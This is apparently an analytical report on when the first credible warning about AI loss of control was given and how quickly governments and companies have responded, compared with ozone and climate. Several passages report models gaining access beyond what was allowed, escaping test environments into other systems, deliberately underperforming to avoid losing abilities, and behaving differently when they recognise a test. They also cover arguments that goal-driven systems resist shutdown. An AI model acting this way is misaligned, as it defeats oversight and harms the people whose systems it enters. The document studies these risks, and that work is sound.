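Good changed position again at 82. In a biographical note for a 1998 award, Good suspected that "survival" in the 1965 opening should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat found it only after Good's death. Like the asbestos industry's unpublished reports, the note is evidence of what somebody believed, but its date is a poor choice for the date of a public warning.

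### From 2008 to 2015

Two papers published in 2008 explained why a machine with a harmless goal might still be dangerous, which Good had not done. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that a powerful AI need not share any human values, and could destroy people without hostility because it had other uses for the matter they are made of. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a sufficiently advanced system reasons to protect itself, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged. For example, a robot built only to win at chess would have a reason to avoid being turned off, because it would then win fewer games.

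The mechanism was now fairly complete, but few experts accepted it. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading society of AI researchers, convened a panel on these fears. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which criticises researchers who dismiss the risk, quotes the panel's conclusion that its members were sceptical of both an intelligence explosion and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

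The argument moved closer to the mainstream in 2013, when Stuart Russell, a co-author of the main AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the problem. In April 2014 Russell, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the cosmologist Max Tegmark asked in an article whether people could control AI at all in the long run. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared a few months later.

According to a review essay by Goertzel (2015), Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and that governments should regulate its development heavily, perhaps restricting it to a small group of approved researchers. Brundage (2015) found the book "markedly more up-to-date, clear, rigorous" than the earlier literature. It gave a cause, a harm, a detailed mechanism and a proposed response, but it had little evidence from real systems, and most of the people building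 those systems rejected its argument.

*Diary of a doomer*, a memoir by the AI researcher David Krueger, describes how the field reacted. Krueger was then studying at the University of Montreal under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Krueger recalls that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. Bengio blamed people who "read too much science fiction" and went on Canadian radio to play down the concerns. The argument on the research group's mailing list drew 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. This is one participant's memory, though Krueger reprints a long email from the time.

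In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had helped found, published an open letter with a list of research priorities. The signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which is a weak form of warning. The list included a more specific concern, that a system choosing the best actions for a task has a reason to avoid being stopped, which becomes a problem if people want to turn it off or give it a new purpose. Krueger complained at the time that the document failed to convey urgency, and suspected that this was deliberate, to gain wider support.

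### The letters and statements of 2023

By 2023 the reception had changed. In March the same institute organised a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, left Google and began to speak freely about the dangers. Later that month several hundred researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Krueger, who initiated the statement, had heard colleagues call such concerns crazy for about a decade.

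Bengio signed too. He had resisted the idea for years, so his support is stronger evidence than that of an expert who believed it from the start. The executives are harder to count as independent because they sell the product. But people worried about AI before any of the three companies existed. This doesn't show that the worry is justified, but it does contradict the claim that executives invented the danger to make their products seem powerful. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, describes staying in 2009 with people near San Francisco who worried about AI, and counting about twenty of them locally.

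The 2023 statement is much less detailed than Wiener's article. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that the statement does not explicitly refer to loss of control. The statement also gives no mechanism or evidence. It shows that many qualified people were worried but does not explain why.

The table applies the five tests to the main candidates.

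| Warning | Cause | Harm | Mechanism | Evidence others could check | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Machines that learn | Machines take control | Outline only | None | Little |
| Good, 1959 | Machines that design better machines | Extermination, as one of two outcomes | Explains the speed, not the danger | None | Little |
| Wiener, 1960 | Learning machines that outpace their operators | Disasters, up to the loss of a nation | Wrong purpose, no time to intervene | IBM's checkers program | Samuel disagreed |
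| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Implied in one clause | As in 1959 | None | Little |
| Yudkowsky and Omohundro, 2008 | Advanced systems with goals | Extinction | Explains why harmless goals can be dangerous | None | Expert panel sceptical in 2009 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Superintelligence | Extinction | Detailed | Little | Russell and a few others |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | AI | Extinction | None given | None given | Hundreds of experts |

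No row passes every test. The mechanism and the expert support came decades apart, so a range from 1960 to 2023 describes the record better than any single year. 1960 is the best match for the ozone hypothesis of 1974, because the texts from both years named a cause, a harm and a mechanism before anyone had seen the damage.

### Why writers choose 1965, 2014 or 2023

By 2026, 61 years had passed since Good's paper, 12 since Bostrom's book and 3 since the extinction statement. Writers who start with Good's 1965 paper rarely mean to accuse anyone of 61 years of neglect. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* credits Good with having "first pointed out" what self-improving machines might do, to support its claim that nothing in principle prevents AI from surpassing people. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon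 and colleagues write that Good "proposed" the idea, and use it to introduce a problem they want to study. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how states should handle advanced AI, goes further by describing Good as "warning" that such machines would leave humans behind.

Most of these writers treat 1965 as the date of an idea rather than a warning. Measuring the delay in responding to AI from that year is like measuring the delay on climate change from 1896, when Arrhenius described the warming but was not alarmed by it.

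The case for 2014 is based on the reaction to *Superintelligence*. Krueger believes the book started discussions that would not otherwise have happened for a long time, because AI researchers engaged with the subject only when they had to defend themselves in public. Those who choose 2023 emphasize who gave the warnings. Singh, a blogger for The Times of Israel, compares the warnings by Bengio and Hinton with Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb, after which institutions formed within years. Singh thinks this "Einstein moment" has already happened several times for AI. The comparison makes a warning's credibility depend on the fame of the person who gives it, which would exclude Lucy Deane's report on asbestos.

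### Misuse, job loss and discrimination

All these dates concern loss of control. Wiener warned about misuse in 1950, ten years before he warned about loss of control. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes a 1950 passage in which he called the machines "helpless by themselves" but feared that one person or a small group could use them to control everyone else. He did not yet believe the argument about loss of control that he made in 1960. The 1950 warning covers political control, so the use of AI by criminals to break into computers needs a later date.

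Job loss from automation had wide public attention by the mid-1960s. About fifteen years after his first book on cybernetics, Wiener wrote that the resulting unemployment was "no longer conjectural". In 1964 thirty-four prominent Americans, including the chemist Linus Pauling, signed *The Triple Revolution*, a document mainly about automation and unemployment. Modern Age reported that more than 500 newspapers and magazines covered it within a year.

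The feared unemployment did not arrive. According to Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now*, this is one reason economists became so confident that new technology creates as much work as it destroys, until Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, began to wonder whether the worriers had been right. Whether the 1964 warning counts as a first warning about AI depends on how broadly the cause is defined. The signatories were writing about factory machinery and early computers, so under a strict definition the first warning would be a later text about systems that do office work.

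Discrimination is the AI harm with the best early evidence. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's Hospital Medical School in London had used a computer program that marked down women and applicants with non-European names. The program copied the pattern of the staff's earlier decisions. The finding identified the cause of a measured harm to real people 35 years before the extinction statement. A claim that society "ignored the warnings about AI" therefore needs to specify the harm, since the evidence was strong for discrimination and almost entirely theoretical for extinction.

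### Is there a consensus date?

Surveys are the most direct measure of what AI researchers believe. In a 2016 survey by Grace's team, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run outcome of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median was the same in a larger survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of those respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

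Gee's levels of proof, where a "scientific suspicion of risk" begins at 10%, describe how sure people are that a hazard exists, while the survey measures how likely researchers think the disaster is. Someone can be certain that nuclear reactors can melt down and still think a meltdown unlikely. A median of 5% therefore doesn't show that the typical researcher suspects no risk. It could mean that most researchers accept the hazard and expect to avoid it, or that they doubt it and gave a number above zero out of politeness. The survey cannot separate the two, and it also mixes loss of control with deliberate misuse.

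The expert reports for governments are clearer about the disagreement. The interim report of 2024 called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious" and added that expert opinion cannot replace research, which was scarce. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that researchers had described how loss of control could lead to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". It also pointed out that losing control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

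Experts broadly agree that the risk deserves study, and a lead time could be counted from that agreement, which dates to about 2023. They do not agree that catastrophe is likely, so a lead time that requires this stronger consensus has no starting date and is undefined rather than censored.

Public attention is easier to date. In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still about half in 2025. That points to 2023, but the polls asked about AI in general, so they include worries about jobs and privacy. There were also earlier peaks. Grace's survey, for example, was the sixteenth most discussed research paper of 2017 by one measure.

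### The case that nobody has given a credible warning yet

Some experts would leave the catastrophe column empty. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, whose effects will be large but will spread over decades as organisations learn to use it. They think people can keep AI under control by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They call catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals a speculative risk, meaning it is uncertain whether the true risk is above zero. On this view, Good, Wiener and Bostrom offered hypotheses, and a credible warning would need observations that settle that uncertainty.

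Casper and colleagues point out, however, that early studies of global warming and the ozone layer also predicted damage before anyone detected it, and that governments were right to take them seriously. But others could test parts of Molina and Rowland's ozone prediction, such as how ultraviolet light breaks up CFCs, and Lovelock had already found CFCs in the air. In 2014, few parts of the argument about AI could be tested. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the steps between a capable system and a catastrophe can be tested separately, and how many of them now have been.

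### Misbehaviour in real systems

A start date can also come from an observation, as with the ozone hole in 1985. In 2024 the interim report called loss-of-control scenarios hypothetical because the general-purpose systems of the time did not exhibit them. Two reports from late 2024 describe behaviour closer to those scenarios.

OpenAI described the first case in its *OpenAI o1 System Card* (September 2024). In a hacking test, an o1 model had to break into a container, a sealed-off environment on the test computer, and read a hidden text. When the container failed to start, the model found a misconfigured interface to Docker, the software that ran the containers, and used it to start a new copy of the container that printed the text. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but noted that the model had gathered extra access when it could not reach its goal by the expected route.

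In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that some models deliberately gave wrong answers on an arithmetic test. Researchers had given the models a document warning that a high score would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. In most runs the instructions also included a goal that a low score would protect, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperformed even without a goal.

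Unlike the older warnings, these reports include evidence from working systems. In the o1 case, the model gained access to more of the computer to finish its task, which is a small example of what Omohundro predicted. The Apollo tests bear on Carlsmith's worry that misbehaviour may become harder to detect. Neither report describes serious harm, though. They are closer to Lovelock's measurements of CFCs over the Atlantic than to the ozone hole, because they confirm one step of a mechanism but not the damage it is predicted to cause. Both cases also come from tests, and Apollo designed its tests to give the models a reason to deceive, so they show what such systems can do but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

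The date depends on how serious the behaviour has to be. Samuel's checkers program had beaten its programmer by 1959. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was meant to win a boat race in a video game but instead circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, because that earned more points than finishing. This was a harmless case of the error Wiener had described. The date is 2016 if that counts as a warning, and 2024 if the warning must involve a general-purpose system that gathers unexpected access or hides its abilities.

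*The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a reason to expect no clear date for the first credible warning about AI. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it. When the same sign returns in a stronger form, people remember the alarm as foolish and dismiss it again. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Will there be warning shots?* advises against waiting for a stark warning and recommends reacting to the ones already visible.

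The idea fits the history of asbestos, where inspectors dismissed weak evidence in 1912 and 1917. But it is hard to test, because any dismissed alarm counts in its favour, sound or not. It also doesn't provide a way to tell early warnings from false ones.

Observed behaviour has another weakness as a starting point. A model that fails a test on purpose, as some did in Apollo's experiments, can look like one that lacks the ability, and testers who are not looking for the difference may miss it. The behaviour may therefore have first occurred some time before it was first reported.

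## Has there been effective action on AI?

Governments and companies have acted on AI many times since 2023, and the EU has passed a binding law, but nobody has shown that any of these steps made AI less dangerous. By the formal standard, which is based only on signatures and legal force, the first law came a year after the 2023 extinction statement. By the behavioural standard, a few companies have changed what they do, mostly in 2026. Nobody can yet apply the counterfactual standard, which compares the danger with and without the action, because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous AI is.

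### Promises by governments and companies

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The Bletchley Declaration has no legal force and sets no limits, but it resembles a framework treaty because the signatories recognised a problem and agreed to keep meeting. Summits followed in Seoul and Paris, along with a series of expert reports for governments that began with the interim report of 2024. If a framework counts as effective action only once a limit has followed, the declaration does not count yet.

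According to the White House (2024), 15 leading American AI companies accepted voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. One commitment was to test systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts.

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first company safety framework, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own. In each, the developer describes dangerous abilities a future model might have, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It promises to test for them and to add safeguards, or stop, if a model reaches a threshold. The developer sets the thresholds itself and can change them. OpenAI's 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

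*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Measured from the incident, this lead time is probably too short to show in whole years. But the open letter of March 2023 had asked every laboratory to pause for at least six months so that society could prepare. OpenAI paused for eleven days to repair its own containment, then resumed training.

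Nine days after the pause began, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives their reports. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

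The accord also had no deadlines until December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold the board committee's first review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In early December, the companies had therefore only promised to hire auditors by a set date, so counting the accord as action in 2026 means counting its signing.

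All the signatories except SpaceX had accepted the 2023 commitments, including the one on testing by independent experts. The accord goes further by asking outsiders to check a company's controls and report to its board. Still, some of the companies' 2026 promises are close to those they made in 2023.

### Laws in Europe and California

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its parts apply on different dates, and an amending law known as the AI omnibus changed some of those dates in July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) set out the changes.

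| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date since the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on generating child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Not in the original | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
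| Rules for high-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, so these duties are the part of the Act most relevant to loss of control. Cooley (2026) notes that the omnibus did not delay them. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, could enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act alone therefore offers formal action dates from 2024 to 2028.

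Much of the work needed to apply the rules is late. Member states had to name their national supervisors by 2 August 2025, but about a year later only a few, including Cyprus, Ireland and Italy, had reported a contact point to the Commission. The Commission planned to publish guidance on reporting serious incidents in August 2025. It opened a consultation on a draft that September, but had not published the final text when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in 2026. The technical standards that companies need for the high-risk rules were also unfinished, which was a main reason for the postponement.

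Observers disagree about whether the postponement weakened the law or made it workable. Agence Europe reported that the Greens and The Left told the European Parliament the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while several groups to their right wanted more simplification. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the Act's core obligations untouched. The postponement also shows why a lead time should not count a scheduled date as the date of action. The high-risk rules were days from applying in July 2026 when the EU postponed them by sixteen months, so a lead time based on the date in the original text would have been wrong.

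California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not set how safe a model has to be, so a developer with a weak framework can comply by following it. The EU's new ban on generating abuse images does set a binding limit, but it concerns misuse, not loss of control.

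### Treaties

The only international treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. It had not entered into force by late October 2026. At that time, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced on 15 May.

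The convention can enter into force no sooner than three months after five signatories have ratified it, including three member states of the Council of Europe, according to the article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories had ratified in December 2026, the convention could not have entered into force before April 2027.

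When the convention enters into force, it may change little in the places that have moved fastest. Each party chooses how to meet its duty regarding private companies, and the EU declared that it would do so by applying the AI Act, which already binds companies there. The convention might add more if a country with no AI law of its own ratifies it.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, have lasted much longer. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to begin developing international rules, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has resisted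 binding rules.

Counted from the start of the talks, the lead time to a binding limit is at least 13 years, because there is still no limit, and it will reach 15 if the experts use all their time. The warning came earlier, in 1960, when Wiener described a machine in charge of launching weapons. This case also suggests that AI's novelty does not explain all the delay, because the harm is easy to picture and governments, as the buyers, have military reasons to keep the option open.

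### When the US government made a company withdraw its models

The most forceful action so far took days. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell or send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this episode and the administration's request that OpenAI limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model together amount to a licensing system in practice.

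On paper the policy was much milder. Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement, but ten days later the government was using compulsion.

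This was a binding limit, because a legal order stopped a company from offering a particular model. For nineteen days it also changed the company's behaviour. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell what officials feared, what changed before the models came back, or whether the order made anyone safer.

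Governments can also reverse their actions. President Biden signed an executive order on safe AI in October 2023, and the White House said in July 2024 that federal agencies had completed every action due by then. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct because Trump revoked it in January 2025. Dating the American response to 2023 therefore relies on an action that lasted about fifteen months. As with the painkiller metamizole, a lead time to the first action can hide what happened afterwards.

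### What would play the part of emissions?

For ozone and sulphur, researchers could count tonnes of pollutant. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage whoever releases it, and manufacturers knew roughly how many tonnes they made. The closest equivalent for AI is the computing power that developers use for training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But a useful outcome measure has to track the danger more closely than computing power does, because two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they do, and few governments want the total used for training to fall.

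Serious incidents are the most obvious candidate, but the data so far are mostly what companies choose to disclose. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and similar disclosures from Meta and OpenAI. Better data may follow. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a larger role for the AI Office, which is to receive reports of serious incidents, and SB 53 requires California to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

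The number of reported incidents is the real number multiplied by the share that somebody detects and reports:

R = N × p.

If the real number of incidents fell from 40 a year to 30 while new reporting rules raised the share reported from 10% to 40%, reports would rise from 4 to 12, and a successful law would look like a failure. If companies become more secretive, a failed law could just as easily look like a success. Anthropic's four cases came to light partly because the company looked for them. AI use is also growing, so the same number of incidents in a later year could mean that each model has become safer.

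**Dangerous behaviour in tests** avoids some of this, since testers can run the same test on every model. Companies publish such results when they release models, as OpenAI did for o1, and outside groups such as Apollo Research run their own tests. The main difficulty is that a model may recognise the test. Suppose a model breaks out of its restrictions in 20% of cases when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises none of the tests, testers measure 20%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of the tests, they measure 2%. Tests also go out of date as models improve, and results from a new test cannot continue a series begun with an old one.

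**The share of frontier models that outsiders have tested** describes what developers do. Calculating it requires a list of all frontier models, but developers run some of them internally for months before release. The accord covers six American companies and no Chinese ones. The measure could also wrongly suggest success at the end of December, when all six companies may have an auditor but the auditors may not have examined anything. An audit also counts the same whether the company fixes the problems the auditor finds or releases the model anyway.

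**Training runs that developers stopped** are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's pause is well documented, and the company had announced a two-week pause of some training in August. More pauses could mean that developers have become more careful or that their models have become harder to contain, while a year without any could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody was willing to stop. Companies also have little reason to announce that they cancelled a run, and they can cancel one because it was too expensive.

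The best of these would probably be the rate of a specified dangerous behaviour on tests that an outside body writes, keeps secret and runs on every new frontier model. The body would also have to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and report incidents alongside the test results. Nobody publishes such a series for all the leading developers. A series starting in 2027 would, like Europe's sulphur figures, begin after the first actions, though testers could also run the tests on older models that remain available.

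### Lead times for AI

The table gives the lead times from four warnings to the main actions. One warning is Wiener's 1960 article, the earliest text to give a cause, a harm and a mechanism. The other three are those that writers most often use as starting dates. The figures in the last row are minimums as of December 2026.

| Action or outcome | From 1960, Wiener's article | From 1965, Good's paper | From 2014, Bostrom's book | From 2023, extinction statement |
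|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments and Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 63 | 58 | 9 | 0 |
| EU AI Act in force, 2024 | 64 | 59 | 10 | 1 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models apply, 2025 | 65 | 60 | 11 | 2 |
| SB 53 in force and Anthropic's models withdrawn, 2026 | 66 | 61 | 12 | 3 |
| Binding international limit, or a lasting fall in an agreed measure of danger | at least 66 | at least 61 | at least 12 | at least 3 |

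Depending on the dates chosen, the lead time for AI is anywhere from 0 to at least 66 years. The choice of warning date accounts for 63 of those years and the choice of action date for only 3, because nearly every action on the list came after the end of 2022. For now, choosing the Bletchley Declaration, the EU's law or the American order as the effective action therefore makes very little difference to the estimate.

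The Commission proposed the law two years before anyone signed the extinction statement, so the proposal cannot have been a response to it, and the 1 in the second row is not evidence of a quick response. The rules for general-purpose models are more likely to have been a response to the warnings of 2023, because lawmakers worked them out during the negotiations, when ChatGPT had already drawn wide attention. The 2 in the third row is therefore the fairest figure for Europe's response to those warnings, though it is uncertain because some lawmakers were working on general-purpose systems in 2022. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, so the lead time from the statement is 0 if they count as the first law.

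Most of the AI Act is about other harms. The finding of discrimination at St George's Hospital Medical School dates from 1988. The Act came 36 years later, and its rules for high-risk uses such as education will come 39 years later if the EU keeps to the new date. But Britain's race relations law already applied to the medical school, and the Commission for Racial Equality used it. If that law counts as the action, the action came before the warning. When an older law already covers the harm, counting only AI laws makes the response look slower than it was.

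### The case that these steps already work

People who think the response is working can cite OpenAI's decision to pause its most valuable work for eleven days after a model went where it should not have. The company resumed with tighter controls. Three competitors have disclosed embarrassing incidents. No company had published a safety framework before 2023, and now a large state penalises companies that break theirs. Action on sulphur and tobacco also began with softer steps before harder rules.

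If a danger does not decrease after action, that is also only weak evidence that the action failed, as with the Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides. AI models are becoming more capable every few months, so safeguards that only stop the danger from growing would be a significant achievement, but none of the measures above would show it clearly.

The absence of a catastrophe since 2023 is weak evidence that action on AI has been effective. If nobody had acted and the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1%, three years without one would still be 97% likely, since 0.99³ is about 0.97. Even at 10% a year, the likelihood would be 73%. One would expect the same record with good safeguards, with useless ones, or with models not yet able to do much damage.

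The pause is better evidence, because it was costly and had a date and a stated cause. It shows that a company can respond to an incident in its own systems. But promises or laws may not have been the reason, since any company would want to keep a research model off the internet, and OpenAI is the only source for what happened.

### The case that they do not

Critics object first that little of this can be enforced. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies choose their own auditors. The one American order that overrode a company's wishes ended after nineteen days, with no public explanation. The EU postponed its high-risk rules by a year or more, and the world's only AI treaty has one of the five ratifications it needs. Enforcement is the only design feature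 that Hoffman and colleagues linked to better treaty results, and most of the AI measures lack it. The comparison with treaties is loose, though, because a handful of companies might respond to pressure that would not move a government.

The incidents are also evidence against the frameworks' effectiveness. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had published safety policies when their models reached beyond the test environments, and the accord's clause about models that "hack" or enter systems in unintended ways was written after those disclosures. A defender can reply that the policies are meant to find and report such cases, and that the known damage was small. Both readings are consistent with four disclosed cases at one company and an unknown number elsewhere.

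The critics' strongest argument is about what the actions aim to do, more than how they are enforced. Apart from bans on particular uses, no law or treaty specifies what a model must be unable to do before a company may train it. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, named specific chemicals and set percentage cuts. The duties for general-purpose models come closest, because they require developers to reduce systemic risks. But the developer makes the first assessment of what those risks are, and the AI Office has had the power to challenge that assessment only since August 2026.

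Because these laws cover only some models and developers so far, researchers may eventually be able to test their effects properly. Developers who released a general-purpose model after August 2025 had to meet the EU's duties at once, while those with older models have until August 2027. SB 53 applies only to the largest developers. Researchers could run the same tests on covered and uncovered models, much as Aakvik and Tjøtta compared countries inside and outside the Helsinki Protocol. They would need to allow for newer models being more capable and larger developers having bigger safety teams. As with the Helsinki Protocol, the companies that signed the accord may already have been the more careful ones.

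## Is the response to AI faster or slower than responses to past hazards?

The response to AI looks faster than the responses to ozone depletion and climate change when measured from public alarm to the first law in one jurisdiction, but slower when measured from the first hypothesis. The response to ozone depletion was faster than the response to climate change for almost any fair choice of start and end dates, but AI's place in the ranking depends on the dates chosen.

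Each row of the table uses the same kinds of warning and action dates for all three hazards. The AI column concerns loss of control. Limits in one jurisdiction and international limits have separate rows, because a single government can act without waiting for the others. The figures are in years, as of December 2026.

| Warning to action | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis to first binding limit in one jurisdiction | 4 (1974–1978) | 43 (1965–2008) | 65 (1960–2025) |
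| First hypothesis to first binding international limit | 13 (1974–1987) | 32 (1965–1997) | at least 66, censored |
| Public salience to first binding limit in one jurisdiction | 3 (1975–1978) | 20 (1988–2008) | 2 (2023–2025) |
| Public salience to first binding international limit | 2 (1985–1987) | 9 (1988–1997) | at least 3, censored |
| First hypothesis to framework treaty | 11 (1974–1985) | 27 (1965–1992) | 64 (1960–2024) |
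| Consensus to outcome date | −1 (1988–1987) | at least 31, censored (from 1995) | undefined |

The ozone case has two dates for public salience. American consumers were boycotting spray cans in 1975, and the ozone hole alarmed people in many countries in 1985. The table pairs the first date with the American ban and the second with the Montreal Protocol.

The interval of −1 year for ozone runs from the International Ozone Trends Panel's report in 1988 to the peak in world emissions of ozone-depleting substances in 1987, both dated by NOAA. The interval is 10 years if it ends instead when chlorine and bromine peaked in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes, in 1998. The comparable consensus for climate is the IPCC's 1995 statement, because in both cases scientists had by then linked an observed change to human activity. AI has no such consensus, so this interval can't be calculated for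 it.

Two of the AI figures depend on a generous reading of what counts as action. The 2025 date is when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. These duties require developers to reduce large-scale risks but don't state by how much. The 2024 treaty is the Council of Europe's convention, which is mainly about human rights and democracy. If it does not count as a framework for loss of control, the treaty cell becomes "at least 66".

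### Which rankings survive a change of dates?

Here, one hazard's response counts as faster than another's only if it is faster under every matched pair of dates. A censored figure, which gives only a minimum, can still be compared with another figure if that minimum is already larger. The wait for an international limit on AI has lasted at least 66 years from the first hypothesis, so it is already longer than the 13 years for ozone.

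The response to ozone depletion was faster than the response to climate change in all six rows. Only one of these results is open to challenge. If ozone's public salience dates from the American boycott of 1975, the Montreal Protocol came 12 years later, compared with 9 years for climate. But 1985 is a better match for climate's 1988 date, because attention to ozone in 1975 was mostly American, while attention to climate in 1988 quickly became international, with the Toronto conference and the founding of the IPCC. Even counting from 1975, the ozone treaty took less time to enter into force, at 14 years against 17 for climate.

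The response to AI is slower than the response to ozone depletion in four rows and one year faster in one. That one-year difference depends on combining American polls, which date public salience to 2023, with a European law. In the United States, the first legal rules on the most capable models took effect in 2026, with California's SB 53 in January and, in June, the order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. That is 3 years after public salience, the same as for the American ban on CFC sprays.

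Whether the response to AI is faster or slower than the response to climate change depends on the row. The response to AI is slower in the three rows that start from the first hypothesis, but much faster from public salience to a limit in one jurisdiction. The comparison from public salience to an international limit is undecided, and AI will have been faster if governments agree a binding limit before 2032.

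The start date for AI matters more than anything else in the table. If Bostrom's 2014 book counts as the first hypothesis, the three rows that start there give 11 years, at least 12 years and 10 years. The response to AI would then be faster than the response to climate change in two of these rows, with the third undecided. It would be slower than the response to ozone depletion in one row and a year faster in the last, with the other undecided.

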